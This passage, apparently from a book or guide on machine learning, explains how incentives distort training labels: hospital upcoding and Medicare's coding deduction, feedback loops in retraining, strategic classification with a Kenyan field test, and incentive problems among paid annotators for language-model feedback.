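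| Patient does not have it | 4.0% | 96.0% |

The table needs the share of true cases that have a positive record. The reviewers found a different rate, the share of positive records that are true, which was 70%.

In ordinary training, the model estimates the probability that a patient has the disease. The *loss* is a penalty for the mismatch between this estimate and the record, and training adjusts the model to minimize the total loss. A common loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded result. If the model gives a patient a 95% chance of disease and the record is negative, the loss is large, at −ln(0.05), or about 3.0.

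The correction adds a step before the comparison. If p is the model's estimate that the patient has the disease, the chance of a positive record is

0.827p + 0.040(1 − p).

For the patient with p = 95%, this gives a 78.8% chance of a positive record and a 21.2% chance of a negative one, so the loss falls from 3.0 to 1.55. It falls because 17.3% of true cases have no code, which makes a missing code only weak evidence against the disease. The correction makes less difference when the model gives a 5% chance of disease and the record is positive, because few healthy patients have a false code. The chance of a positive record is 7.9% in that case, and the loss falls from 3.0 to 2.53.

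The loss is smallest when p satisfies the same equation. If 12% of a large group of similar patients have positive records, then 0.040 + 0.787p = 0.12, so the model learns a p of about 10.2%, which matches the true prevalence in the example. After training, the developer removes the extra step and uses p itself.

The result is sensitive to the false positive rate because most patients are healthy. If that rate were 5% instead of 4%, the prevalence would be 9.0%, and if it were 3%, the prevalence would be 11.3%. A developer should repeat the training with the highest and lowest plausible rates and check whether the model's decisions change.

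### When one table is not enough

The table assumes one chance of a positive record for all true cases and another for all non-cases. Strategic recording usually breaks this assumption. Suppose 10% of patients at each of two hospitals have the disease. Hospital A records the disease in 95% of its true cases and 7% of its non-cases, while Hospital B records it in 70% and 1%. The average rates are close to those in the table, but applying the table to both hospitals gives badly wrong answers.

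| | True prevalence | Positive records | Corrected with one table | Corrected with the hospital's own rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 10% | 15.8% | 15.0% | 10% |
| Hospital B | 10% | 7.9% | 5.0% | 10% |

With one table, patients at Hospital A appear three times as likely to have the disease as those at Hospital B. Differences this large are realistic, since Schwarzkopf and colleagues found even larger ones between German hospitals.

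With these rates, at least about 4.0% of any group should have positive records, even if no one in it is ill. If only 2% of the patients at a large clinic have positive records, the equation gives a negative prevalence, so the table must be wrong for that clinic.

Adding the hospital to the model's inputs doesn't solve the problem and can make it worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows this with simulated arrests. If two people have been arrested equally often, the one from the heavily policed neighbourhood has probably committed fewer crimes, because the police there catch more offenders. That person is also more likely to be arrested again. Using the neighbourhood as an input will therefore make a model better at predicting arrests but may make it worse at predicting crime.

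The same thing can happen with diagnoses. If two patients have the same number of recorded conditions, the one at the hospital that codes more heavily is probably healthier but more likely to receive another code next year. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend dropping an input if, with the other inputs held constant, it is related to the proxy in one direction and to the truth in the other. Analysts can estimate the first relationship from the data, but they need a reference set or an assumption for the second. Extra inputs generally help when the errors in the proxy are pure noise.

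The better remedy is to use separate error rates for each hospital, and for each period and type of patient if the errors also vary by those. Borderline patients often need their own rates because false codes cluster among them. But each additional group needs its own reviewed charts, and a small sample gives an imprecise rate.

A developer who is uncertain about the rates can use a *Bayesian measurement model*. The developer gives each unknown rate a range of plausible values, called a prior, and the program estimates the true states and the rates together. If the priors are wide, the predictions have wide margins of error. A hierarchical version can also treat the hospitals as related, which moves the estimate for a hospital with few reviewed charts closer to the average of the others.

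*Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) applies such a model to diabetes in the United States, where an estimated 29% of diabetics without health insurance are undiagnosed, compared with 16% of those with insurance. If 10% of each group had a diagnosis, and every diagnosis was correct, the true rates would be about 14% for the uninsured and 12% for the insured.

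Their model gives each person an unobserved severity of diabetes. People have the disease if their severity is above one threshold, and are diagnosed if it is above a second, higher threshold. The threshold for diagnosis is higher for uninsured people than for insured people. The researchers trained the model on diagnoses alone, then checked it against measured blood sugar. Ordinary models trained on the diagnoses underestimated everyone's risk, and adding insurance status as an input made these models worse. The researchers' model made predictions that closely matched those of a model trained on the true disease status.

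This was a favourable test because good estimates of undiagnosed diabetes already existed, and the diagnoses alone could not have supplied the two thresholds. The published version also assumes that nobody has a false diagnosis. That is reasonable when patients lack access to doctors, but not when hospitals upcode. Mikhaeil and colleagues suggest letting the threshold vary at random to allow for false diagnoses. A developer could also lower it for hospitals that are paid for recording the diagnosis code, but would need outside evidence of how far to lower it.

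When that evidence is thin, a range of answers may be the useful result. If the model recommends the same patients whether 5% or 25% of codes are false, the uncertainty doesn't matter much. If the recommendations change completely, the developer needs more reviewed charts.

### Medicare's flat deduction

Medicare corrects private insurers' risk scores by subtracting the same percentage from all of them. The law has required a deduction since 2010. It was 3.41% at first, and the legal minimum has been about 5.9% since 2018. Medicare may deduct more than the minimum but never has, and CMS's *Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Advantage (MA) Capitation Rates* (2026) keeps the deduction at 5.90%.

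An average deduction is simple and doesn't require proving anything about a particular insurer. But MedPAC projects that private plans' scores in 2026 will be about 10% higher than those of similar people in traditional Medicare, and still about 4% higher after the deduction. Removing the whole difference would take a deduction of 9.3%.

Even then, the deduction would be wrong for most insurers. In 2024, coding at the ten largest ranged from about 8% below traditional Medicare's level to about 20% above it. The table shows what happens to four imaginary insurers in that range. Their members are all equally ill and would score 1.00 in traditional Medicare.

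| Score the insurer reports | After a 5.9% deduction | After a 9.3% deduction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| 1.10 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| 1.20 | 1.13 | 1.09 |

An insurer that codes exactly like traditional Medicare loses 6% of its payment to the deduction, while the heaviest coder still gains 13%. The larger deduction corrects the average but takes even more from the insurer that didn't exaggerate. MedPAC found that about half of insurers, with 16% of members, didn't code heavily enough in 2024 to offset the deduction, while the other half came out ahead. An insurer with a low score may have accurate records or may be missing real illnesses, but it loses money to the deduction either way.

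The deduction also leaves almost all of the incentive to add codes in place. Coding one of the 20 most common conditions adds an average of about $3,400 a year to an insurer's payment, or about $3,200 after the deduction. Insurers can spend part of the extra money on benefits that attract members. In one of MedPAC's examples, two plans cover identical patients, but the one that codes more heavily has $52 per member per month for extra benefits and the other has $15.

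MedPAC prefers to remove the sources of the extra codes first, for instance by ignoring diagnoses that come only from health assessments, and then apply either a flat deduction or one that rises with the insurer's coding. Some evidence suggests that removing the sources works better. Medicare's newer payment formula drops or limits codes that private plans used much more than traditional Medicare did. In 2024, it reduced the measured excess by an average of 11.5 percentage points for insurers whose coding had been 20–25% above traditional Medicare's, and by only 1.6 points for those that had been up to 10% below.

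The average itself is in dispute. *7 Medicare Advantage numbers to know in 2026* (Becker's Payer Issues, 2026) reports that an analysis CMS leaders contributed to put the 2022 coding gap at roughly 2%, while MedPAC had estimated 10%. The average may also change as insurers learn which codes the new formula rewards. *Contextualizing new estimates of coding intensity in Medicare advantage* (Adler, Feyman and Ippolito, 2026) calls for research on this response.

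Multiplying every risk score by 0.94 may improve a forecast of how many beds a hospital group will need. But it leaves the patients in the same order, so if the group uses that order to choose who gets help, it will choose the same people as before.

### Deleting suspect records

A developer may want to delete labels that look false instead of correcting them. This can work if the deletion follows a rule about where a record came from. For example, Medicare will ignore most diagnoses from chart reviews that aren't linked to a visit for 2027. Insurers submitted 88.8 million of these unlinked reviews in 2023, and CMS could not match about 85% of them to any recorded visit, even when it allowed the dates to differ by up to three days.

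Several organisations objected that some chronic conditions don't produce a visit every year, so the rule would make the most complicated patients look healthier than they are. CMS replied that insurers can still report any diagnosis they link to a documented service. It made an exception for people who move from one private insurer to another, because the new insurer may not be able to link the diagnosis to an earlier visit.

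Deleting records is riskier when a program selects them for looking unusual, because patients from rare groups look unusual too. Suppose a dataset has 9,800 ordinary patients, 300 of them with false positive labels, and 200 patients with a rare genetic condition. In the rare group, 40 people have the disease the model is meant to predict, but their symptoms differ from other patients'. The program flags 260 of the 300 false labels and 30 of the 40 correct positive labels in the rare group.

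If the developer deletes all the flagged records, the rare group shrinks to 170 people, of whom only ten have the disease. Its disease rate falls from 20% to about 6%, and the model learns that these patients are at low risk. This happens even though 90% of the flagged labels are false, which is a very good result by the usual measure. Before deleting anything, the developer should compare the share of records that would be removed from each group, and have people check a sample of the flagged records from small groups.

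The percentage of flagged labels that are false is one kind of *detection score*, a measure of how well an audit finds bad labels. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) compared ways of finding image labels that an attacker had changed, and retrained the model on what each method kept. A better detection score did not always lead to a better model, because some false labels do much more damage than others, and an audit can find many harmless ones while missing the damaging ones. Deleting more bad labels also stopped helping after a point.

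These effects were found where attackers tried to plant a hidden fault in an image classifier. Doctors and coders aren't doing that, so the effects may differ in size for medical records, but the same method of comparison applies. A developer can train one model on all the records, another on those the audit keeps, and a third after deleting as many records at random as the audit removed. The developer should then score all three against the reference set, with separate results for rare groups. Scoring them against the original records would favour the model trained on the false labels.

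### Choosing a correction

Sometimes no correction is good enough. Suppose 30% of true cases and 25% of non-cases have a positive record. The correction then divides by the 5-point difference, so an error of one point in the share of positive records changes the estimated prevalence by 20 points. In other cases, nobody can measure the truth. Mikhaeil and colleagues conclude this about predicting crime from arrests, where any answer depends on assumptions about how much crime goes unseen.

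A developer who abandons a label may still be able to continue the project by paying for new labels or replacing the model with a simple rule based on laboratory values. It may also be enough to drop one bad code and keep the rest. Medicare did this when it removed angina, a type of chest pain, from its payment formula because private plans recorded it so much more often.

The table matches each correction to what the developer knows about the error.

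| What the developer knows | Correction this permits | Failure to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Another outcome is closer to the goal and harder for writers to influence | Predict that outcome | Equally ill people in different groups have different outcomes |
| The date when each group of writers learned of the incentive, with enough data from before it | Train on the earlier data | Care has changed, true cases are missing, or today's inputs are distorted |
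| Error rates from a reference set, similar for all writers and patients | One table of error rates | A group has fewer positive records than the false positive rate allows |
| Error rates that differ between groups, with enough reviewed charts in each | A separate table for each group | Small samples make the rates unreliable |
| Only a plausible range for the error rates | Bayesian measurement model | Decisions change a great deal within the range |
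| Only the average inflation | Subtract it from totals, not from individual scores | Careful writers lose and heavy exaggerators still gain |
| Which records look suspicious, but not how many are false | Have people judge them again before deleting any | Rare groups lose true cases, or the retrained model is no better |
| Neither the size nor the direction of the error | Abandon the label | The replacement has the same incentive behind it |

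## Retraining a model when its users write its data

A corrected label still describes records that people wrote before the model existed. After release, staff see the model's scores and may start writing with them in mind, as some of CONCERN's nurses did. The scores can also change the records without anyone intending it. A sepsis alert may prompt a doctor to order a blood culture, and the culture then helps the patient meet the definition of sepsis in the next training set.

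Developers usually retrain a model on recent data when it becomes less accurate. If those data are partly a response to the previous model, retraining can correct its errors, preserve them or make them larger.

### What a writer gains by changing an entry

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) treats the problem as a game with two players. The developer first publishes a rule that accepts or rejects each case. The other player then changes the case to maximize the payout minus the cost of the change. The paper's example is school admissions. The number of books in a home predicts how well a child does at school, but books are cheap, so parents who knew that a school counted them could fill the attic with books nobody reads, and the rule would stop working even though no one had lied.

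The same calculation applies to a diagnosis code. Suppose a code brings a hospital $500, and adding it falsely takes $50 of staff time and carries a 5% chance of a $4,000 penalty. The expected cost is $250, so a hospital that cares only about money adds the code. If the chance of a penalty rises to 15%, the expected cost is $650 and the hospital does not add it.

A developer who knows how much people can inflate their scores can set the cut-off to allow for it. In an example from *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020), people qualify if their true score is at least 50, and the developer publishes a cut-off of 52 because people can raise their scores a little. Every decision is then correct, but only because people who truly score 50 or 51 inflate their scores to get what they already deserve. Anyone in that range who reports honestly loses out, much as careful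 insurers do under Medicare's flat deduction.

Hardt and colleagues found efficient ways to compute a near-best rule when the cost of a change has a simple form, like the price of the extra books. They proved that the problem is NP-hard for costs in general, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. The game also assumes that the developer has honest labels and that the other player can alter only the inputs. This is a more practical difficulty, because in a hospital the same staff may write both. A developer who wants to use this approach therefore still needs labels from a reference set.

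### How retraining settles on a wrong answer

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies a broader problem. A prediction is *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that thinks a customer is likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Strategic classification is a special case. Applying the broader theory requires knowing how far the data move when the model changes, but not what people want.

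Suppose 10% of a hospital's patients have a condition and the records are accurate until the first model is introduced. That model predicts a rate of 10%. Software using the model then suggests the diagnosis to doctors, who add false codes for a share of patients equal to half the predicted rate. The next records show 10 + 5 = 15%, and the model trained on them predicts 15%. Each new prediction is 10 percentage points plus half the previous prediction, so the predictions rise from 10% to 15%, 17.5% and 18.75%. They approach 20%, because 10 plus half of 20 is 20.

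Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data that results from its use yields the same model. The model that predicts 20% is stable and agrees exactly with the records, which also show 20%, even though half of the codes behind that figure are false.

If doctors instead add one and a half times the predicted rate, the predictions run 10, 25, 47.5 and 81.25, and the next would pass 100%. The loop stops only when every patient has the code. If doctors add exactly the predicted rate, the predictions climb by 10 points a round. The response can also be negative, for instance if a high predicted rate brings in auditors, and a strong negative response makes the predictions swing back and forth. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the loss function is smooth and curves upwards enough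 to have one clear minimum. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge.

In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) is more optimistic about strong responses. He writes each new model as a stable signal, which doesn't depend on the model, plus the last model multiplied by the strength of the feedback. Developers can limit the feedback with *regularization*, a penalty that pulls predictions towards zero. In the runaway example, a penalty that halves every new model makes each one equal to 5 plus three-quarters of the last, and the models settle at 20. That level is still wrong, but Hardt shows that the ranking of cases eventually follows the stable signal, however strong the feedback.

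That result requires the feedback to be equally strong for everyone, but hospitals seldom respond alike. Without a penalty, a hospital with a true rate of 10% settles at 20% if its response is 0.5 and at 12.5% if its response is 0.2. A third hospital, with a true rate of 12% and no response, stays at 12% and ranks below both, although its patients are the sickest. Hardt's formulas for uneven feedback account for these differences. The stable signal can also be inaccurate, because it includes any upcoding for payment that a hospital was already doing before the model arrived.

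### Why a manipulable input should get less weight

A stable model can also be less accurate than another the developer could have chosen, because the more a decision depends on an input, the more people manipulate that input and the less it reveals about them (Frankel and Kartik, 2019, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*).

Suppose a model scores patients by multiplying their recorded severity by a weight, w. True severity has a variance of 1. Writers exaggerate in proportion to w, but some exaggerate much more than others, for reasons unrelated to how ill their patients are. If everyone exaggerated by the same amount, the developer could subtract it. The harm comes from the differences between writers, which have a variance of 2 when w is 1. The average squared error is then (1 − w)² + 2w⁴. The first term is the error from not fully counting true severity, and the second is the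 error from differences in exaggeration.

| Weight on recorded severity | How a developer would arrive at it | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | Best fit to records from before release | 2.00 |
| 0.59 | Repeated retraining | 0.41 |
| 0.50 | Allowing for the writers' response | 0.38 |
| 0 | Dropping the input | 1.00 |

The weight that was perfect for the old records does twice as badly as ignoring the input. Retraining improves on this, but the weight swings between high and low for several rounds and then settles at 0.59. Lowering it slightly from there would barely affect how well the model fits the current records, but it would give writers less reason to exaggerate, so the next records would be more informative.

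The developer has to commit to the lower weight of 0.50. Writers exaggerate less at that weight, so fitting the model to the new records gives a weight of 0.67. A team that retrains automatically would accept this apparent improvement and end up back at 0.59. Frankel and Kartik suggest in their slides that a government or a large company such as Google could keep to such a commitment, whereas a competitive lending market would settle where retraining does.

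An input that users can manipulate may deserve more weight, rather than less, if the people who find it easiest to change are also the ones the developer wants to identify. In that case, the manipulation itself helps identify them.

### Paying Kenyans to game a formula

Until recently this work was almost entirely theoretical. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2023), in *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, describe what they believe is the first field test of a model trained to expect manipulation. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that imitated Kenya's popular digital credit services, which use people's phone activity to decide how much to lend them. The app recorded when people called and texted, which apps they used, where they were and how full the battery was. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans,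 so they paid small weekly rewards instead.

In some weeks, participants received the same payment whatever they did, which showed how they normally used their phones. In other weeks, the app offered each person a randomly chosen price, sometimes negative, for one behaviour. One such offer was 12 Kenyan shillings for every incoming call, up to 250 shillings.

The researchers used the responses to estimate how hard each behaviour was to change. They assumed that changing a behaviour by an amount d takes effort worth ½cd² cents, where c is higher for behaviours that are harder to change. Someone paid b cents per action then does best by adding b/c actions. The estimated c was about 0.035 for texts sent and 0.48 for calls made, so paying one cent per action should produce about 29 extra texts a week, but two extra calls. The person at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy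 to change behaviour as the person at the 10th.

To train the manipulation-resistant rule, the researchers replaced each person's usual behaviour with the behaviour they expected once the rule was in force. They calculated this as the usual amount plus the rule's weight on that behaviour divided by the cost of changing it. They then searched for the weights that gave the smallest error after those changes. The ordinary rule came from LASSO, a form of regression that drops weak inputs. It paid 0.63 cents per call made, deducted 0.40 cents per text sent and added a little for texts received. The resistant rule paid 0.54 cents per call, cut the penalty for texts sent to 0.11 cents, gave no weight to texts received and added a small penalty for evening texts.

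In the final weeks, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app predicted that they had a high income. The researchers randomly chose which rule each person faced and whether the app showed the formula and a calculator for trying different numbers of calls and texts. The table gives the typical error in dollars, which is the difference between what the rule paid people and what they should have received for their actual income.

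| Condition | Ordinary rule | Resistant rule |
|---|---|---|
| Usual behaviour, no reward for changing it | 3.57 | 3.58 |
| Rule in use, formula hidden | 3.55 | 3.53 |
| Rule in use, formula shown | 3.68 | 3.48 |

On ordinary data, the ordinary rule did better by one cent, so a developer would have chosen it. When people knew the formula, the resistant rule's error was 5% smaller than the ordinary rule's, and 12% smaller across all the characteristics that the researchers tried to predict. A later version of the paper, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), estimates that showing people the formula worsened the ordinary rules' performance by 23% and the resistant rules' by 9.3%, with standard errors of 5.9 and 4.2 percentage points.

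The direction of these results is more convincing than their size. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income, so neither rule identified high earners well. The income comparison in which participants were shown the formula rests on 164 person-weeks. Participants also had to make real calls to change their data, whereas a nurse or coder can add an entry in seconds, so the effort involved would be very different in a hospital.

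A hospital can hardly measure those costs by paying staff to write misleading entries, but it could ask them how easy each field is to change. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, including researchers and online workers, how Kenyans would respond to the payments. Their answers correlated only weakly with the measured costs (0.30). Even so, an August 2026 online appendix to the study estimates that a rule based on these guesses would reduce the error for income from $3.88 to $3.64 when the formula is public. A rule based on the measured costs would reduce it to $3.59. The guesses made no difference for intelligence, the other characteristic tested this way. The appendix also explains how to estimate costs where a rule is already in use, but the developer has to vary the rule's weights at random, and the results depend more on the assumed form of the costs.

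### When the model labels its own training data

New labels are expensive, so a developer may have people label a few new cases and let the current model label the rest. *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents* (Xie and Zhang, 2024) shows how this can go wrong when applicants adapt to the model.

In their illustration, a college starts with four labelled applicants, two of them qualified. Four new applicants prepare to meet the current model's standard. Only three become qualified, but the model accepts all four and labels them as qualified. People label two more applicants, one of whom is qualified. Seven of the ten labels in the training set are now positive, up from two of four, so the next model accepts more applicants, and the process repeats.

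Xie and Zhang prove that, under their assumptions, the acceptance rate rises in every round. If humans label too small a share of the cases, the model eventually accepts everyone. In simulations with 100 human labels for every 2,000 from the model, acceptance approached 100% on several datasets. The share of applicants who were truly qualified could fall, because easier acceptance gives people less reason to improve.

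These applicants actually improve when they change their inputs. If they misreported their inputs instead, false labels like the fourth applicant's would be normal, and I would expect the gap between acceptance and qualification to widen faster.

Xie and Zhang propose labeling by chance. If the model gives an applicant a 60% chance of being qualified, the program labels that applicant positive with 60% probability, instead of always rounding up. This kept the rates steady in their simulations. But it doesn't remove bias in the human labels. If those labels underrate one of two equally able groups, the gap between the groups persists.

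Hardt reaches a more reassuring result for language models that train partly on their own text. If 10% of each round's data is real and the rest comes from the latest model, the model's distance from the real data shrinks by 10% a round, leaving about 35% of it after ten rounds. This is compatible with Xie and Zhang's result because their original process turns every probability into a yes or no. Text sampled from a model reflects its probabilities, as labelling by chance does. But Hardt's result assumes that the real data comes from a source the model doesn't influence. New hospital records don't meet that condition if their writers can see the model's scores, though newly judged charts come closer to meeting it.

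### Secrecy, published rules, fewer inputs and scheduled retraining

Keeping the formula secret can work for a while. Kenyans who didn't see the formula showed no statistically clear change in behaviour. But Hardt and colleagues point out that rules leak, and that outsiders can often work them out from the decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) studies people who estimate the rule from the cases they can see. Björkegren and colleagues recount a news report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's approvals for several months, then took $30,000 in a day. Hospital staff who see hundreds of scores a week can work out the rule more easily. Secrecy also leaves the calendar of incentives incomplete, because nobody knows when the writers worked out the rule.

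Publishing the formula provides that date and lets people see how the model evaluates them. It makes sense only if the developer has already allowed for people's response to the formula, and even then it had a drawback in Kenya.

Dropping the inputs that are easiest to manipulate requires no estimate of manipulation costs, and it works well when a laboratory value can replace them. Otherwise it can discard too much information. In simulations based on the Kenyan data, it sometimes left LASSO with no useful inputs. Reducing an input's weight is often better than removing it. In the severity example, a weight of 0.50 gave less than half the error of a weight of zero.

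Scheduled retraining keeps up with genuine changes in patients and treatment, but it responds to manipulation only after the model has made mistakes. In the Kenyan simulations, about four rounds of retraining brought the ordinary rule close to the resistant one, but then it got worse again. The rule for intelligence ended up worse than it was before any retraining. In an invented example from the same paper, the retrained rule was still fluctuating after 1,000 rounds. One late version had a squared error of 1.4 on its training data and 11,612 in use, compared with 9.2 and 1.9 for the resistant rule.

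For most hospital models, it is safest to start by assuming that staff will learn the formula and giving low weights to inputs they can easily change. Later retraining can keep those weights fixed while updating the others. The developer should raise the low weights only if newly judged charts, rather than the latest records, support the change.

### What to monitor after release

Averages across a hospital group can hide a strong response at one site, so a developer should track each quantity separately by hospital, profession, record software, and whether staff can see the score.

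| Quantity to track | Warning sign | Other explanation to check |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of positive labels and average of each important input | A jump after staff begin to see scores | Sicker patients, a new form or fuller recording |
| Average prediction of three successive models on the same kinds of patient | The second change is as large as the first, or larger | A trend in the patients, or chance |
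| Number of cases on each side of the alert threshold | A new pile-up on the side that suits the writer | Rounding |
| Precision against the records and against newly judged charts | A widening gap | Too few charts |
| Deaths or organ failure among positive cases | A fall as positive labels become more common | Milder real cases or better treatment |
| Share of new labels that people made without seeing the model's answer | A fall below the planned minimum | A temporary staff shortage |

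The second row uses Hardt's method for measuring feedback. In the first loop, the prediction rose by 5 points and then by 2.5, so the response is 2.5/5, or 0.5. The calculation fails if the patients are changing too, and it is unreliable when the changes are small. With 10,000 records per round and a rate of about 10%, chance can easily move the rate by 0.8 points between rounds, so rises of 0.4 and then 0.3 points can't be used to measure the feedback.

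A comparison group makes these signs easier to interpret. The developer can run the model silently on some wards, where staff never see the scores, and check whether recording changes there too. But withholding a useful score can harm patients. In the CONCERN trial, patients had a lower risk of death when staff could see the score. If the developer instead introduces the model one ward at a time, the wards still waiting serve as a temporary comparison group, and all of them eventually get the scores.

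The team should write down its stopping rules before each retraining run, while it has no new score to defend. Any of these results should stop the release of the new version:

- It beats the current model against the records but not against newly judged charts.
- Its gap between the two scores has grown by more than the margin of error in any large group of writers.
- The estimated feedback is close to one or above it, and the changes are too large to be chance.
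- People have independently labelled fewer new cases than the plan requires.

Stopping a retraining run leaves the current model in use, which is also a risk if patients really have changed. People with no stake in the records should then judge a random sample of recent charts from the groups that triggered the warning, including charts without the diagnosis. Retraining can go ahead if they confirm the new cases. If they reject them, the developer should correct the labels or lower the weight of the affected input before trying again. If staff are using the current model's scores to make decisions about those patients, the team may need to raise the alert threshold or switch the model off in the meantime.

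## Annotators whose pay depends on how their labels are scored

Reference sets and retraining checks both need people who gain nothing by giving one answer instead of another. Paid annotators, who label data or compare a model's answers, often do have something to gain. The company that hires them usually can't tell which labels are right, so it scores the annotators on something easier to measure, such as speed or agreement with colleagues. Annotators who understand how they are scored can raise their scores without labeling more accurately.

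### How a comparison trains a language model

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. For each task, a contractor reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques several answers from the model.

Developers can use such judgements to train a *preference model*, which estimates how likely people are to prefer one answer to another. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each answer a score, r. The probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)). Answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer that scores one point higher wins 73% of the time. The developer then trains the language model to write answers with high scores, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

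Suppose hurried annotators pick the longer of two equally good answers 73% of the time. The preference model learns to score the longer answer a point higher, and the language model learns to write long answers. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) explains that training makes such errors worse because it favours the answers that the preference model overrates. *BA-DPO* (2026) adds that biases common to many annotators don't average out. Random guesses do less damage because, like random errors in diagnosis codes, they leave the ranking intact if there is enough data. A scoring rule is dangerous because it can push many annotators towards the same error.

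### Scores for speed and agreement

The Communications Workers of America and a partner organisation surveyed 160 American data workers and interviewed 15 for the union's report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. Of those surveyed, 69% had to meet an average time for each task, and more than half of this group said the time was often too short to do the work accurately. One worker, who checks YouTube videos for rule-breaking, described having five minutes for a video that could last three hours. Anyone who took ten minutes would still get paid for five. At the survey's median wage of $15 an hour, that would cut pay to $7.50 an hour.

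Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, quotes a similar account from someone who rated answers by Google's Gemini. Her time limit per task fell from 30 minutes to 15, and in that time she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words per response. The union has an interest in showing bad conditions, and its sample is small, but a fixed payment per task rewards reading less, whatever the exact percentages are.

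Scoring annotators on agreement rewards them for guessing what others will say, although it seems a better measure because careful people should often reach the same answer. Suppose an annotator finds a joke offensive and expects 70% of colleagues to disagree. An honest answer then has a 30% chance of matching a randomly chosen colleague's, and the opposite answer has a 70% chance. If everyone reasons this way, the dataset will show that the joke offended nobody, when it offended 30% of them.

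Many annotators don't know exactly how their employer scores them. Only 14% of the workers in the union's survey said the standards for keeping their job were completely clear, and 31% had been suspended at some point. Annotators may still change their labels to fit what they believe the standards are, so the calendar of incentives for an annotation project should include rumours as well as written rules.

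### Gold questions

A *gold question* is an item with a known answer that the company mixes into ordinary work to check the annotator. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) mentions a rule of thumb, developed for tasks such as estimating prices, that the number of gold questions should be the square root of the number of labels a person provides. Someone who labels 400 items would answer 20 gold questions.

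A 20-question test gives only a rough measure of an annotator's accuracy. An annotator who is right 80% of the time will usually get between 13 and 19 questions right, and one who is right 90% of the time will usually get between 16 and 20. A company that dismisses everyone who scores below 17 will lose some of its better annotators and keep some of the worse ones.

Checco and colleagues showed that annotators can also identify likely gold questions by pooling what they have seen, because companies tend to reuse a small set. Suppose 100 people label 10,000 items, with four people per item, so each person labels 400. Everyone also gets the same 20 gold questions. Two people who compare their lists will find about 32 items in common, 20 of them gold. If a third person joins, the three will share the 20 gold questions and, in most cases, nothing else. They can then get excellent scores by answering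 those 20 carefully, even if they guess the rest.

The company could prevent this by giving each gold question to only four people, like any other item, but it would then need 500 gold questions instead of 20. Writing them by hand is expensive. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing* discusses a cheaper source, "programmatic gold", which software generates.

A gold question also rewards agreement with whoever wrote its answer. That is reasonable for asking whether a photograph contains a bicycle, but there may be no right answer to which of two poems is better. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes an alternative to gold questions for checking comparisons made by ordinary users. The developer shows answers from two models, one known to be better, and checks how often each user prefers the better model's answer. The weaker model will sometimes give the better answer, so this check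 is informative only over many comparisons. If the developer paid people based on the result, they could learn to recognise the stronger model's style and choose its answers without reading them.

### Handing the task to a language model

Asking an AI is now the quickest way to produce a plausible label. In 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West estimated that 33–46% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, used a language model when asked to summarise research abstracts (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*). A follow-up that July on another platform, Prolific, put the share at about a third (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023).

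In a second experiment on Prolific, the researchers assigned 720 workers to groups with different instructions and obstacles to using a language model. With no restrictions, an estimated 27.6% used one. This fell to 15.9% when the researchers directly asked workers not to and showed the abstract as an image, which made copying harder. Self-reports were unreliable, as only 11 of the 31 workers whom a strict test identified as using a model admitted it.

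These workers would have scored well on ordinary measures of quality. Summaries that the researchers' detector classified as AI-written kept 40.1% of the essential keywords, compared with 31.2% for the others. They also resembled one another more closely, so they would probably have scored higher for agreement too. This similarity may do little harm if the developer only wants summaries, but it does much more if the developer wants to know how people write or what they think.

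These early estimates are out of date, and the newer figures measure slightly different things. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which 34% of Prolific participants said they used language models for open-ended questions. In the paper's own survey, conducted between August 2025 and March 2026, 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers had noticed AI use. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had noticed it. The share of researchers who noticed AI use is a poor guide to the share of answers affected. Nine of the survey's 155 respondents admitted using AI to fill in parts of it.

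The researchers who noticed AI use mostly detected it from a suspicious writing style or very fast completion. Most excluded or marked the answers, but 13.6% of these researchers kept some without any special treatment. Detection should be even harder when annotators only choose between two answers, because there is no writing to examine.

Accounts from annotation firms suggest that paid professionals also use AI to do their work. Cox's *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026) reports that contractors on OpenAI projects were fired for it. One said that people "are let go for it all the time". Mercor, a company that supplies such contractors, told Cox that its contracts forbid using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. Neither Cox nor Mercor says how common this is.

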